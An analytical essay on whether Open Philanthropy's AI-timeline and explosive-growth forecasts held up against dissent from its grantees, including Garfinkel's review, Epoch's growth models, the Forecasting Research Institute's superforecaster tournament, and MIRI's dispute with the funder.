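Garfinkel then looked at archaeological studies that estimate past populations from the number of bones, charcoal and other remains dated to each period. Most showed a surge that the researchers often linked to the start of intensive farming, and in many the population then leveled off or fell. He relied on the published graphs without reanalyzing the data, and later put the chance that they were useless for settling the question at one in three. He had also used genetic estimates, but a commenter pointed out that these can fall while the number of people rises. Garfinkel agreed that they probably could not help.

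He leaned toward a different account, in which growth jumped around the Industrial Revolution because some barrier fell or some new process began. He cited the economic historian Robert Allen, who argues that trade made British wages unusually high while coal was cheap, so labor-saving machines were worth inventing. Invention then became self-sustaining and spread abroad. Allen's account fits the location of the Industrial Revolution better than Kremer's theory does. China had about 30 times as many people as Britain, but historians generally think it made little technological progress in the same period. Farming economies before the Industrial Revolution also got nearly all their energy from plants and animals, which limited how much each person could produce.

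Garfinkel concluded that there was less reason to expect an explosion in growth than people might suppose, but he did not argue that AI would fail to cause one. In a reply to Roodman, he reasoned that if growth has already jumped twice, with farming and with industry, the chance of at least one more jump should be above 50%.

It is unclear whether the review counts as a grantee's dissent in the way Epoch's publications do, because Garfinkel called it "a hobby project that got out of hand" and named no grant that paid for it.

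### How the funder's staff responded

In a reply to Garfinkel's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 were too unreliable to use. But he thought this removed only one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration, and that a theory of separate jumps was more complicated and needed its own evidence.

Christiano also showed that the evidence for accelerating growth depends heavily on the population estimate for year 1. Suppose population grew fivefold between year 1 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown 13,000-fold between 10,000 BC and year 1, far more than anyone believes, so growth must have sped up. But if population only doubled between year 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives about a 100-fold increase, which is much more plausible and requires little or no acceleration. An error of about a factor of two in the year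 1 estimate could therefore determine whether growth appears to have accelerated.

Roodman mostly agreed with Christiano. He objected that Garfinkel had often tested whether B was 1, when any value above zero, including Roodman's own estimate of 0.55, leads to an explosion. He also complained that Garfinkel had no explicit model of random error, without which it is hard to say that one theory fits better than another. Garfinkel accepted both criticisms. Roodman conceded that growth may well have come in bursts, and gave significant weight to the possibility that they were all in the past. But he noted that the economist Robin Hanson had extrapolated from a series of bursts and predicted that the next would double the economy in days or weeks.

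Karnofsky responded on his blog, Cold Takes, in *A note on historical economic growth*. His best guess is that the data are ambiguous but fit accelerating growth reasonably well.

Garfinkel reviewed a draft of Davidson's 2021 report in depth, and Davidson listed the unreliable ancient data among the objections he found partly convincing. Davidson accepted that growth might have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600 CE, credited Garfinkel with proposing a single slow jump after that, and suggested further research on their disagreement. He still thought the feedback loop had played an important part, partly because of Kremer's comparison of five regions that had been isolated from each other since about 10,000 BCE. The more people a region had started with, the more advanced its technology was by 1500.

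Davidson's other defense is weaker. He reported that moving all the ancient figures to the top or bottom of their plausible ranges changed Roodman's median date by less than five years. But Garfinkel had already explained why the model would predict an explosion from almost any history that starts slow and ends fast, so the stability of its prediction is no evidence that the model is right. Davidson acknowledged that poor data undermined the case for trusting the model.

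Still, Davidson needed only to show that economics does not rule out explosive growth. Even if Garfinkel was right about everything, he had removed one reason to expect such growth but given no reason to rule it out. He disagreed with the funder's staff about inputs and method, but his conclusion did not undermine their reasons for funding AI safety.

### Epoch's review of the objections

Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023) relied much less on ancient history. They cited Garfinkel's doubts about the data, but found the case for explosive growth persuasive even if the feedback loop did not explain the past. Open Philanthropy supported the project, and Davidson gave feedback.

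One of their calculations assumes no technological progress at all. If AI can do any worker's job, the economy can build more workers, and output grows more than 30% a year when:

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

Here c is the cost of building an AI system that does one person's work, and s is the share of income the economy invests. They put c at about $15,000, based on the price of chips and an estimate of the brain's computing power. At that cost, an investment rate of 20%, which is ordinary for a Western country, is enough for explosive growth. If matching a brain takes ten times as much computation, explosive growth looks unlikely until chips get cheaper.

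Erdil and Besiroglu weighed nine objections and found none decisive. They took these most seriously:

- **Regulation.** Governments could restrict large training runs or ban AI from certain jobs. But they would have to cooperate for decades while giving up enormous wealth and military power. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, and smugglers got it out anyway.
- **Scarce land, energy and equipment.** The economy cannot grow forever, but the authors estimated that it could expand at least a hundredfold before running out of land or sunlight.
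- **Slow automation.** If physical work proves very hard to automate, the gains could be spread over so many decades that growth never reaches 30%. They found this more convincing than most objections.
- **Unreliable AI.** People might have to keep supervising systems they cannot trust.

They judged each of these unlikely to prevent explosive growth, and thought it very unlikely that the difficulty of research would do so.

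For the last objection in the list, the answer depends heavily on bottlenecks. If AI does unlimited work on every task except a fraction f, output rises by a factor of f^((1 − ρ)/ρ), where ρ measures how easily one task can replace another, as in Davidson's takeoff model. If people still do a tenth of the tasks and ρ is −1, output rises 100-fold. If they do a quarter and ρ is −2, it rises only eightfold. Even a 100-fold rise averages less than 30% growth a year if it takes 18 years or more.

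In a 2024 revision, they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

| Forecast | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman's model | Median date of infinite output | 2047 |
| Davidson's version of the model | Median first year of 30% growth | 2082 |
| Davidson's own judgment | Chance of 30% growth by 2100 | about 30% |
| Garfinkel | Chance of another jump in growth, if past growth came in jumps | above 50% |
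| Erdil and Besiroglu | Chance of 30% growth by 2100 | about 50% |

Epoch's review therefore disagrees with the funder's researcher only in being more confident. Its support for him is also not fully independent, because Erdil and Besiroglu cited Cotra's biological anchors report and Davidson's takeoff report to argue that automation would not be slow. Neither report expects full automation to require vastly more computation than the first economic effects of AI.

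Their estimate is also compatible with Erdil's later, slower forecast. Even if growth did not reach 5% until about 2060, there would still be 40 years left in the century for it to reach 30%.

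## A funded tournament whose forecasters expected slower progress and less risk

Erdil and Besiroglu gave explosive growth this century about even odds. Superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, put the chance at about 3%, although their question required only 15% growth in a single year. They made that forecast for the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania. Open Philanthropy has awarded FRI more than $17 million.

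The forecast came from FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Open Philanthropy's *University of Pennsylvania — Forecasting Tournament Planning* records $275,000 in October 2021 for Tetlock's team to plan a possible large tournament. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, says the funder gave no money specifically for the tournament that followed. FRI's first large award, $6,305,675 over three years, came in December 2022, after forecasting had closed. FRI was therefore a grantee when it published the results in July 2023.

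### Four months of argument

The tournament had 169 participants, including 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons, climate change or existential risk in general. They first forecast alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams. In the last stage, they saw another team's forecasts and arguments.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) wanted the forecasters to persuade each other. FRI's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the tournament rewarded both accurate predictions and written arguments that made other people's predictions more accurate. Waiting until 2100 to pay forecasters was impractical, so for distant questions FRI used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for correctly predicting what other skilled forecasters will say.

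The largest disagreement was about AI. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views.

FRI followed up with *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a study of 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. The worried group, all experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the skeptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. That gap is much wider than the tournament's, partly because FRI chose people with views at both extremes.

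### Cotra's model with the forecasters' numbers

Several tournament questions resembled inputs to Cotra's biological anchors report. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, a post Hadshar wrote with FRI, compares the tournament forecasts with Cotra's values.

| Input | Cotra | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
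| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the computation needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

Some of these gaps come from the wording of the questions. FRI asked about the retail price of chips, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that big companies get, which explains most of the difference in the first row. On algorithms, the superforecasters expected faster progress than Cotra did, but they were predicting improvements in image classification, not general AI. When Hadshar adjusted their forecast to assume slower progress for this reason, the model's output hardly changed.

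The two doubling times matter far more. The superforecasters expected the largest training run of 2050 to cost about $300 million. At the compute prices they forecast for that year, a dollar would buy about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the run would use roughly 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Under Cotra's assumptions, the largest run would already be more than a thousand times that size in 2044.

Hadshar kept Cotra's estimates of how much computation transformative AI needs and replaced the other inputs with the tournament's. The percentages below are the chances that some project could afford enough computation by each date.

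| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date for transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Superforecasters, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

Even 2090 is much earlier than the superforecasters would have accepted. Cotra's model with their inputs gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when FRI asked them directly after the tournament, their median answer was 3.75%. FRI's definition, AI that produces a year of more than 15% growth, is easier to meet than Cotra's, so the difference in definitions cannot explain why their direct answer was so much lower.

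However, their answers were inconsistent. They gave a 3.75% chance of such growth from AI by 2070 but only a 3% chance of such growth from any cause by 2100, though the second probability can't be lower than the first. They put the chance of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labor, at 13% by 2070. Yet *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives their median date for "advanced AI" as 2060, against 2046 for AI experts. The questions used different milestones, but people who had thought hard about the subject would probably have given more consistent answers.

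Whatever their exact views, the superforecasters clearly rejected the funder's reasons for urgency. Karnofsky's 2016 argument relied on a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, while the superforecasters put the chance at less than 4% even by 2070. This conflict is deeper than Epoch's corrections to growth rates or Erdil's date of 2045, because Open Philanthropy would have had to reconsider how much it spent on AI safety if it had adopted the superforecasters' numbers. But FRI took a smaller risk than that suggests, because it was reporting other people's beliefs, including those of experts who were more worried.

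### The billion-dollar training run

The forecasts for the cost of the largest training run are the easiest to check. Cotra and the superforecasters predicted the same quantity one year apart, and their figures differed almost 30-fold.

Cotra extrapolated from rapid growth in the late 2010s and checked the result against what companies such as Google could afford. The superforecasters mostly multiplied current costs by a modest factor. Their teams argued that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years, that big technology companies were cutting costs, and that a shortage of training data would keep models small. Some thought companies had been spending for status. Participants who predicted higher costs cited fierce competition between rich companies and the money that better AI would earn.

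Discussion made the experts less accurate on this question. They started with much higher forecasts than the superforecasters and lowered them after hearing the arguments, while the superforecasters raised theirs only slightly.

These figures soon proved too low. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* cites Epoch's estimate that OpenAI spent $50 million training GPT-4 at some point in 2022. The forecasters could not have used that estimate, which appeared in 2023, but OpenAI had probably spent much of the money before the forecasters submitted their final answers. For 2025, Epoch has estimated that xAI's Grok 4 cost about $490 million to train.

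| Year | Cotra's forecast (2020) | Superforecasters' forecast (2022) | Estimated cost of a leading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | at least $20 million | | $4.6 million (GPT-3) |
| 2021 | at least $80 million | | |
| 2022 | | | $50 million (GPT-4) |
| 2024 | | $35 million | |
| 2025 | $1 billion | | $490 million (Grok 4) |
| 2030 | about $4 billion | $100 million | |
| 2050 | | $300 million | |

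Cotra's forecasts were too high for the models whose costs outsiders have estimated. Her forecast of a $1 billion training run by 2025 was twice the estimated cost of Grok 4. But she expected companies to keep their most expensive runs private, and one may have spent that much without outsiders knowing. She became less confident in the $1 billion figure in 2022, after technology stocks fell.

The superforecasters were much further off. A developer exceeded their 2024 forecast two years early, and Grok 4 cost more than they had expected anyone to spend in 2050. Their 90% range for 2024 was also far too narrow, with an upper end of $70 million. By Epoch's measure, costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year, or doubling about every seven months, while the superforecasters had expected a doubling to take more than eight years.

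Cotra's greater accuracy on spending removes the main reason that the tournament's inputs gave a date of 2090. It does not show that she was right about when transformative AI will arrive, because spending is only one input to her model and the forecasters did not supply the most uncertain part, the amount of computation required.

### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By the autumn of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. FRI scored the forecasts on those questions and published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more.

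| Outcome | Probability from AI experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

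AI systems reached the gold standard at the Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, in July 2025.

A general habit of expecting slow change cannot explain the forecasters' errors about AI, because they overestimated progress in two other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air that year as the machines actually removed.

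Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but the typical individual forecaster did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. This reflects poorly on the forecasters in the case of AI, where several trends were already steep in 2022.

The people who underestimated AI progress did not necessarily underestimate the danger, since a person can expect very capable AI soon and still think people will keep control of it. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on all the short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risk. But most of those questions were not about AI, so good forecasts about hydrogen or nuclear weapons may have hidden a weak record on AI. Four AI benchmarks are also too few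 to settle how likely extinction is.

The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%.

### Whether forecasters sensed which answers were welcome

These errors came up in the late-2025 debate over whether Open Philanthropy's grantees told it what it wanted to hear. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky blamed selection effects and researchers knowing who paid them. He wrote that together these were enough for a funder to hire supposed superforecasters and get a forecast of a 1% chance that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025.

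He got some details wrong. FRI's figure was 2.3%, and one participant in the debate read the tournament's published percentiles as implying at least 5%. Open Philanthropy had paid for Tetlock's planning but had not hired these forecasters. But the forecast was far too low on any reading, and his question about why still needed an answer.

Another participant replied that a bias toward the funder would have produced the opposite error. Cotra had predicted a $1 billion training run by 2025, while the superforecasters had predicted $35 million by 2024. Anyone trying to please Open Philanthropy should have predicted much faster progress, and a funder choosing forecasters who agreed with it would have chosen people with earlier dates. The participant guessed the funder's view on the Olympiad from the 8% given by Christiano, who was close to its staff. Yudkowsky had given 16%.

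The participant thought the simpler explanation was that almost everyone had underestimated AI in the early 2020s. Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, had separately commissioned forecasts of AI progress that were also far too low. The participant believed Open Philanthropy had not paid for them. Some of the funder's advisers had also earned unusually high returns by betting that AI would progress faster than markets expected.

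Yudkowsky answered that a funder can ask for disagreement but welcome it in only one direction. He said that all the money in Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest went to arguments for later AI or lower risk. Forecasters or their organizers might likewise have understood that they should challenge the funder by being more skeptical than it was. On this view, the gap between $35 million and $1 billion is no defense, because the funder wanted that kind of disagreement.

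The contest cannot have influenced the forecasters directly, because Open Philanthropy launched it in March 2023, five months after they had finished. At most, it is evidence of an attitude they might have picked up earlier, and there is little sign of that attitude in their answers. They expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra expected, though on a narrower task. Skewing a short-term forecast also meant giving up rewards for accuracy.

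Ignorance explains the errors better than a wish to please the funder. Some teams used chip data so old that the lowest future prices they predicted were higher than prices at the time. Others assumed that training costs would stay near $10 million because recent costs had been near that level. Teams guessing what a funder wants to hear would have no reason to make these mistakes.

Epoch's work is further evidence that the grantees were not all trying to please their funder. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts with Epoch's timeline model. For growth in spending and progress in algorithms, the tournament's 90% intervals do not overlap with Epoch's 80% intervals. Open Philanthropy was therefore supporting two organizations whose published numbers contradicted each other, with Epoch's implying faster progress than Open Philanthropy's own reports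 and the tournament's mostly implying slower progress.

Yudkowsky's suggestion is more plausible as a claim about what Open Philanthropy rewarded after the forecasts were made. In September 2023, it gave FRI a $75,000 prize for its write-up of the tournament, which Schukraft called "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview." The prize shows that Open Philanthropy would pay for a result that weakened its case for urgency. Only an equally generous reward for a forecast of much earlier AI or much higher risk would show that it welcomed challenges from both sides.

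### Later panels and grants

Open Philanthropy later funded more forecasts of this kind, giving $1,071,000 over two years for a panel of AI experts who would regularly predict AI's abilities, use and economic effects (*Forecasting Research Institute — AI Progress Forecasting Panel*). The money came from its program on AI risk, so the staff responsible for AI safety grants were supporting a project that might well contradict them again.

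In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, about four times the level at the time. The median expert also gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics. But nearly all the panel's forecasts fell far short of the imminent superintelligence that the leaders of AI companies were warning about. The experts also disagreed widely. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half came from each expert's own uncertainty.

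A 2026 study of the American economy conflicts more directly with the funder's old reports. The typical respondent in every group expected AI to advance substantially by 2030 but the economy to grow only 2.5% a year, compared with official medium-term forecasts of about 2%. Even when asked to suppose that AI would soon surpass people at many mental and physical tasks, the experts expected growth of only about 4% a year. They thought the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for roughly half of the drop, or about 10 million jobs. Cotra's definition of transformative AI required growth of 20% to 30%, so these experts doubted that even very capable AI would have the effect whose timing she was trying to forecast.

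Open Philanthropy increased its funding for FRI after FRI published the tournament. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* recorded $10,080,000 over three years, 60% more than the awards of December 2022. The funder had by then had 19 months to react to the results, so this grant is better evidence of tolerance than the 2022 money, which it committed before the results were public. But AI had improved much faster in those months than the superforecasters predicted, which made their challenge to the funder's views easier to tolerate.

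FRI may find the next renewal harder. A February 2026 update to Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* announced that the funder was winding down its Forecasting Fund, which included the 2025 award. The closure affects many other projects, including AI tools for forecasting, and came two and a half years after FRI published the tournament, so it is weak evidence that the funder was reacting to FRI's findings. FRI's current award should last until about early 2028. After that, FRI would have to seek money from another Coefficient Giving program, such as the AI risk program that paid for its expert panel.

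## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's attack on the funder's timeline

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Open Philanthropy supported from 2016 to 2020, thought that the funder expected AI too late and worried about it too little, the opposite of what the tournament's superforecasters thought. In December 2021, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that Cotra's method could not work and that her median forecast was too late. Four years later, he accused Open Philanthropy of letting forecasts like hers decide who got money.

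### Grants from a skeptical funder

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In 2013 it changed its name and turned mainly to technical research, most of it highly theoretical. One problem it studied was how a machine should assign probabilities to logical statements that would take too much computation to verify.

Open Philanthropy investigated MIRI's research at unusual length before its first grant. Four technical advisers, including Christiano and Amodei, and eight outside academics reviewed recent results that MIRI had chosen. One program officer also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on a program with little potential to reduce the danger from AI. It compared the output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision.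 MIRI had predicted that, whether or not the work was good, the reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion.

The funder therefore decided against a grant of about $1.5 million a year for two years and instead gave $500,000, which MIRI (2016) announced as its largest grant so far. Open Philanthropy gave this money partly because MIRI thought catastrophe unusually likely, and it believed the field needed some people who concentrated on how standard approaches could go wrong. But it complained that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made mainstream researchers more dismissive of AI safety. It expected to renew the grant after a year, but warned that it was unlikely to keep doing so two or three years later without a stronger case for the research.

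| Date | Amount | Basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | Doubts about the research, outweighed by other considerations |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years | A very positive outside review |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years | A committee's recommendation |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | The combined judgments of the same committee |

The 2017 review came from a leading machine learning researcher who admired MIRI's work on uncertainty about logic. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* explains that the funder was still skeptical but now thought the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. Open Philanthropy aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

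In 2020, Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the arguments for and against MIRI much as before, but its grant that year was larger than all its earlier ones combined. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* lists $6,243,750 of the 2020 grant. The rest apparently came from Ben Delo, who had joined Open Philanthropy in funding this kind of work, according to MIRI (2020). All the grants to MIRI total about $14.8 million, including a separate $150,000 from Open Philanthropy for retraining programmers in AI safety.

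The February 2020 grant is the last on record, and neither side seems to have explained publicly why there were no more. The grant came seven months before Cotra released her draft and 22 months before Yudkowsky attacked it. His essay therefore can't have influenced any of the grants in the table, though it may have hurt MIRI's chances of getting another.

### Why the brain might predict nothing

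Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) consists largely of imaginary conversations. In the first, set in 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec defends a forecast he actually made, that strong AI would arrive around 2010. Yudkowsky was eight at the time, but he gives his younger self the reasoning he would use in 2021. He points out that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, and that nobody would expect AI to arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He sees no better reason to expect it once a computer can do as many operations as a brain.

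Brains and computers use their resources differently, so matching one quantity may not produce the same result. The computation a machine needs also depends on how well its designers understand intelligence. They may need very little if they understand it well, but an enormous search for a working design if they don't. Cotra did allow for better algorithms, but as a gradual reduction in the computation needed to train a large neural network. Yudkowsky thought that any AI built around 2040 would come from a method that nobody yet knew and that used computation differently from the start.

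He also distinguished between predicting an invention and predicting when it will arrive. People predicted nuclear weapons, for example, but not that they would arrive in 1945. He thought forecasters almost never get the timing right until about two years beforehand, and often not even then.

The date Moravec predicted for strong AI passed without it. Forecasters like him had started from the computation of a single brain, and Yudkowsky noted that Cotra's proposal would supposedly require ten trillion times as much. If biology can justify figures that far apart, the forecast depends mostly on which figure the forecaster chooses. This is a serious objection to Cotra's report because its own estimates span thirteen orders of magnitude.

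He also made a weaker argument from "Platt's law," a half-serious rule that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's forecast of 2050 fits the rule, but Moravec's was only 22 years ahead. Past failed forecasts are also poor evidence against a forecast whose probability is spread over most of a century.

Yudkowsky kept his criticism of the method separate from his opinion about the date. He wrote that Cotra's estimate would reveal very little about when AI will arrive even if one accepted its approach, and that his own model gave earlier dates. But he did not publish that model in a form that others could check, so readers could test only his criticism. Astral Codex Ten noted that he offered few numbers. The clearest came from a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan, at even odds and not entirely serious, that AI would kill everyone by 2030.

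In 2025, a commenter tried to compare Cotra's and Yudkowsky's forecasts of a single milestone, AI that could kill everyone and then run the economy without them. The commenter guessed that Cotra's 2020 views implied a median of about 2056 and that Yudkowsky's scattered remarks implied 2028 to 2030. The commenter thought it slightly more likely than not that such AI would arrive before 2037, which would make Yudkowsky closer. Yudkowsky rejected the comparison. He thought it was better to admit ignorance than to publish a long argument from false premises, and said he had called Cotra's dates too late only because people insisted that he name a direction.

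### Karnofsky's and Alexander's replies

Karnofsky replied about three weeks after the essay appeared. He complained that Yudkowsky made Cotra seem to assume that AI would come from the machine learning methods of the day. Karnofsky read her as using those methods to set a rough limit on how long AI would take. On his reading, developers will eventually be able to afford to build AI with those methods even if nobody finds anything better, and a better method would only bring AI sooner.

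Yudkowsky had anticipated this defense. In his essay, an imaginary Open Philanthropy spokesman suggests that 2050 might be a soft upper limit, because new methods will probably make AI possible earlier. Yudkowsky replies that 2050 would then be predictably too late as a best guess. He adds that researchers might not know how to build AI even with that much computation, in which case 2050 is not an upper limit.

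Karnofsky's own forecast makes his defense harder to accept. In 2021, he put the chance of transformative AI by 2060 at 50%, a later median than Cotra's. If he saw 2050 as a limit that new methods would probably beat, he should have expected transformative AI before then. He could have had other reasons for a later date, but the idea of a limit is not one of them.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, took a position between the two. He accepted that computation drives AI progress fairly reliably and that the things people build are usually within a few orders of magnitude of nature's efficiency. Given both assumptions, he thought Cotra's report should change a reader's opinion at least slightly, which contradicts Yudkowsky. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who defended Cotra's approach in 2025, said that the assumption about efficiency rested on a short document comparing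 natural and artificial objects, and called that support small and fragile.

By 2026, Astral Codex Ten no longer found a date in the 2050s plausible, and said current opinion ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. But it also credited Cotra with predicting the AI boom and the importance of larger training runs, and judged that most challenges to her assumptions had failed. Yudkowsky's view of the date has therefore held up better than his view of the method. The analyst who put Epoch's growth rates into Davidson's model got a date of late 2034 while still assuming that computation determines what AI can do.

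In 2025, a critic of Cotra's method gave Yudkowsky's side another argument by pointing to the twenty-year gap between her median and the one Kokotajlo got from the same spreadsheet. The critic said that if one model can give either date, people probably start with an intuition and then look for inputs to match. Kokotajlo agreed that people often do this, but remembered the model changing his intuition. Epoch's work is a better defense of the method because its growth rates are measured, although the amount of computation that AI needs is still a guess.

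### The argument over who controlled the money

Yudkowsky posted *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* on two forums on December 20, 2025. He had been telling people privately that Open Philanthropy's mistaken forecasts had controlled its funding, and he wanted anyone who knew better to correct him. His evidence was a conversation he remembered having with staff about MIRI's chances of funding, in which they named Cotra's report and one by their colleague Joe Carlsmith as representative of the funder's views. No document or second witness confirms the conversation. If he remembers it correctly, it probably happened after February 2020, because Cotra had not yet released her report when MIRI received its last grant.

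Carlsmith had estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5%. Yudkowsky thought the figure was so low because Carlsmith had divided the danger into many steps and multiplied their probabilities, which compounds small errors. With six steps, for instance, raising the probability of each from 60% to 80% raises the result from about 5% to 26%.

Changing Yudkowsky's mind would take evidence that people who expected AI within thirty years, or who thought ruin more than 10% likely, had controlled substantial money before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. He would not count private disagreement among staff or public statements that AI might come by 2036.

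Karnofsky, who had overseen the funder's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, replied that he had spent a lot of time on what to do if AI was ten, five or three years away. By late 2025, he thought transformative AI would more likely than not arrive by about 2031, so he accepted that his old timelines might look bad. But he denied that bad forecasts must lead to bad decisions. A trader can choose sensible trades without forecasting the full range of future prices, and Karnofsky thought a 10% to 50% chance of AI by 2036 had been enough to justify urgent action. He also recalled that many people with the shortest timelines had wanted faster spending and less work on policy, and believed that following them would often have made the grants worse.

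A commenter whom another participant called Buck answered more directly. He had claimed that most of the funder's AI safety money went to scenarios with earlier AI and higher risk, and he explained that many staff thought they could do more good in those scenarios. Suppose a funder gives early AI a 20% chance, but expects a grant to achieve ten times as much there because few others are preparing for it. Early AI then accounts for 0.2 × 10 = 2 units of expected benefit, and later AI for 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The funder should therefore plan mainly for early AI, even if it believes AI will probably come late.

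Shah agreed that this reasoning had made the funder's median largely irrelevant to its technical research grants. He had done his doctorate at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley group that Open Philanthropy funded. He has long thought the danger smaller than Yudkowsky does, so he is not a neutral judge of MIRI's complaint. He told AI Impacts in an interview that one reason for his view is that a gradual takeoff would let people correct AI systems along the way. But he largely accepted Yudkowsky's description of the funder's beliefs around 2020, including a 10% chance of ruin, so their dispute was about the effect of those beliefs.

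Open Philanthropy's account of the 2016 grant supports Buck and Shah. The advisers strongly agreed that MIRI's theoretical research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the technique behind most of today's AI. So the funder rated MIRI lower partly because its work was better suited to AI arriving late. This is stronger evidence than anyone's memory, since the funder published it nine years before the argument began. But it covers only the first grant, and Yudkowsky's recollection concerns a later period.

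*Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* drew different replies on the Effective Altruism Forum. Yudkowsky had included effective altruists at Oxford in his accusation. The philosopher Toby Ord answered with results from a 2017 exercise he ran at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Eight people gave median dates for human-level AI, ranging from 2024 to 2079, with 2034 in the middle. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, remembered that at about that time, close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff expected AI in 10 to 20 years. He thought people around the funder had generally expected AI earlier than the date forecast in Cotra's report.

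These replies weaken the charge that everyone in those circles believed AI would arrive late. They do not meet Yudkowsky's standard, because what people wrote in a private exercise may not have influenced any grant.

The takeoff report raises the same difficulty. Davidson released it two months after ChatGPT, but the engineer who dated its basic argument to December 2021 said that a nearly final version was ready well before ChatGPT. Shah added that a large bureaucracy could hardly have changed its strategy, cleared the report and polished it in two months. This is a convincing answer to any suspicion that Open Philanthropy held back a forecast of faster change until such forecasts became respectable, but the existence of an unpublished report is not evidence that its conclusions directed money.

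Yudkowsky was not persuaded by the argument that the funder had at least prepared for early AI. He compared the funder to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship who announces, while someone else is calling passengers to the lifeboats, that the ship has a 10% chance of sinking within the week. He said such an expert may do more harm than good by making the alarm sound excessive. Buck replied that the comparison failed because Open Philanthropy had been one of the main organizations acting on the possibility of early AI, though neither of them could show what would have happened without the funder.

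### What the disagreement cost MIRI

Nothing stopped MIRI's people from publishing. Yudkowsky attacked Open Philanthropy's best-known forecast less than two years after MIRI's largest grant, and the funder had known about MIRI's pessimism before giving it any money. But Yudkowsky was a co-founder with his own reputation, and MIRI had other donors. Open Philanthropy had aimed to cover only half of MIRI's budget in 2017, far less than its later share of Epoch's donations. A junior researcher at a more dependent organization could not safely assume the same freedom.

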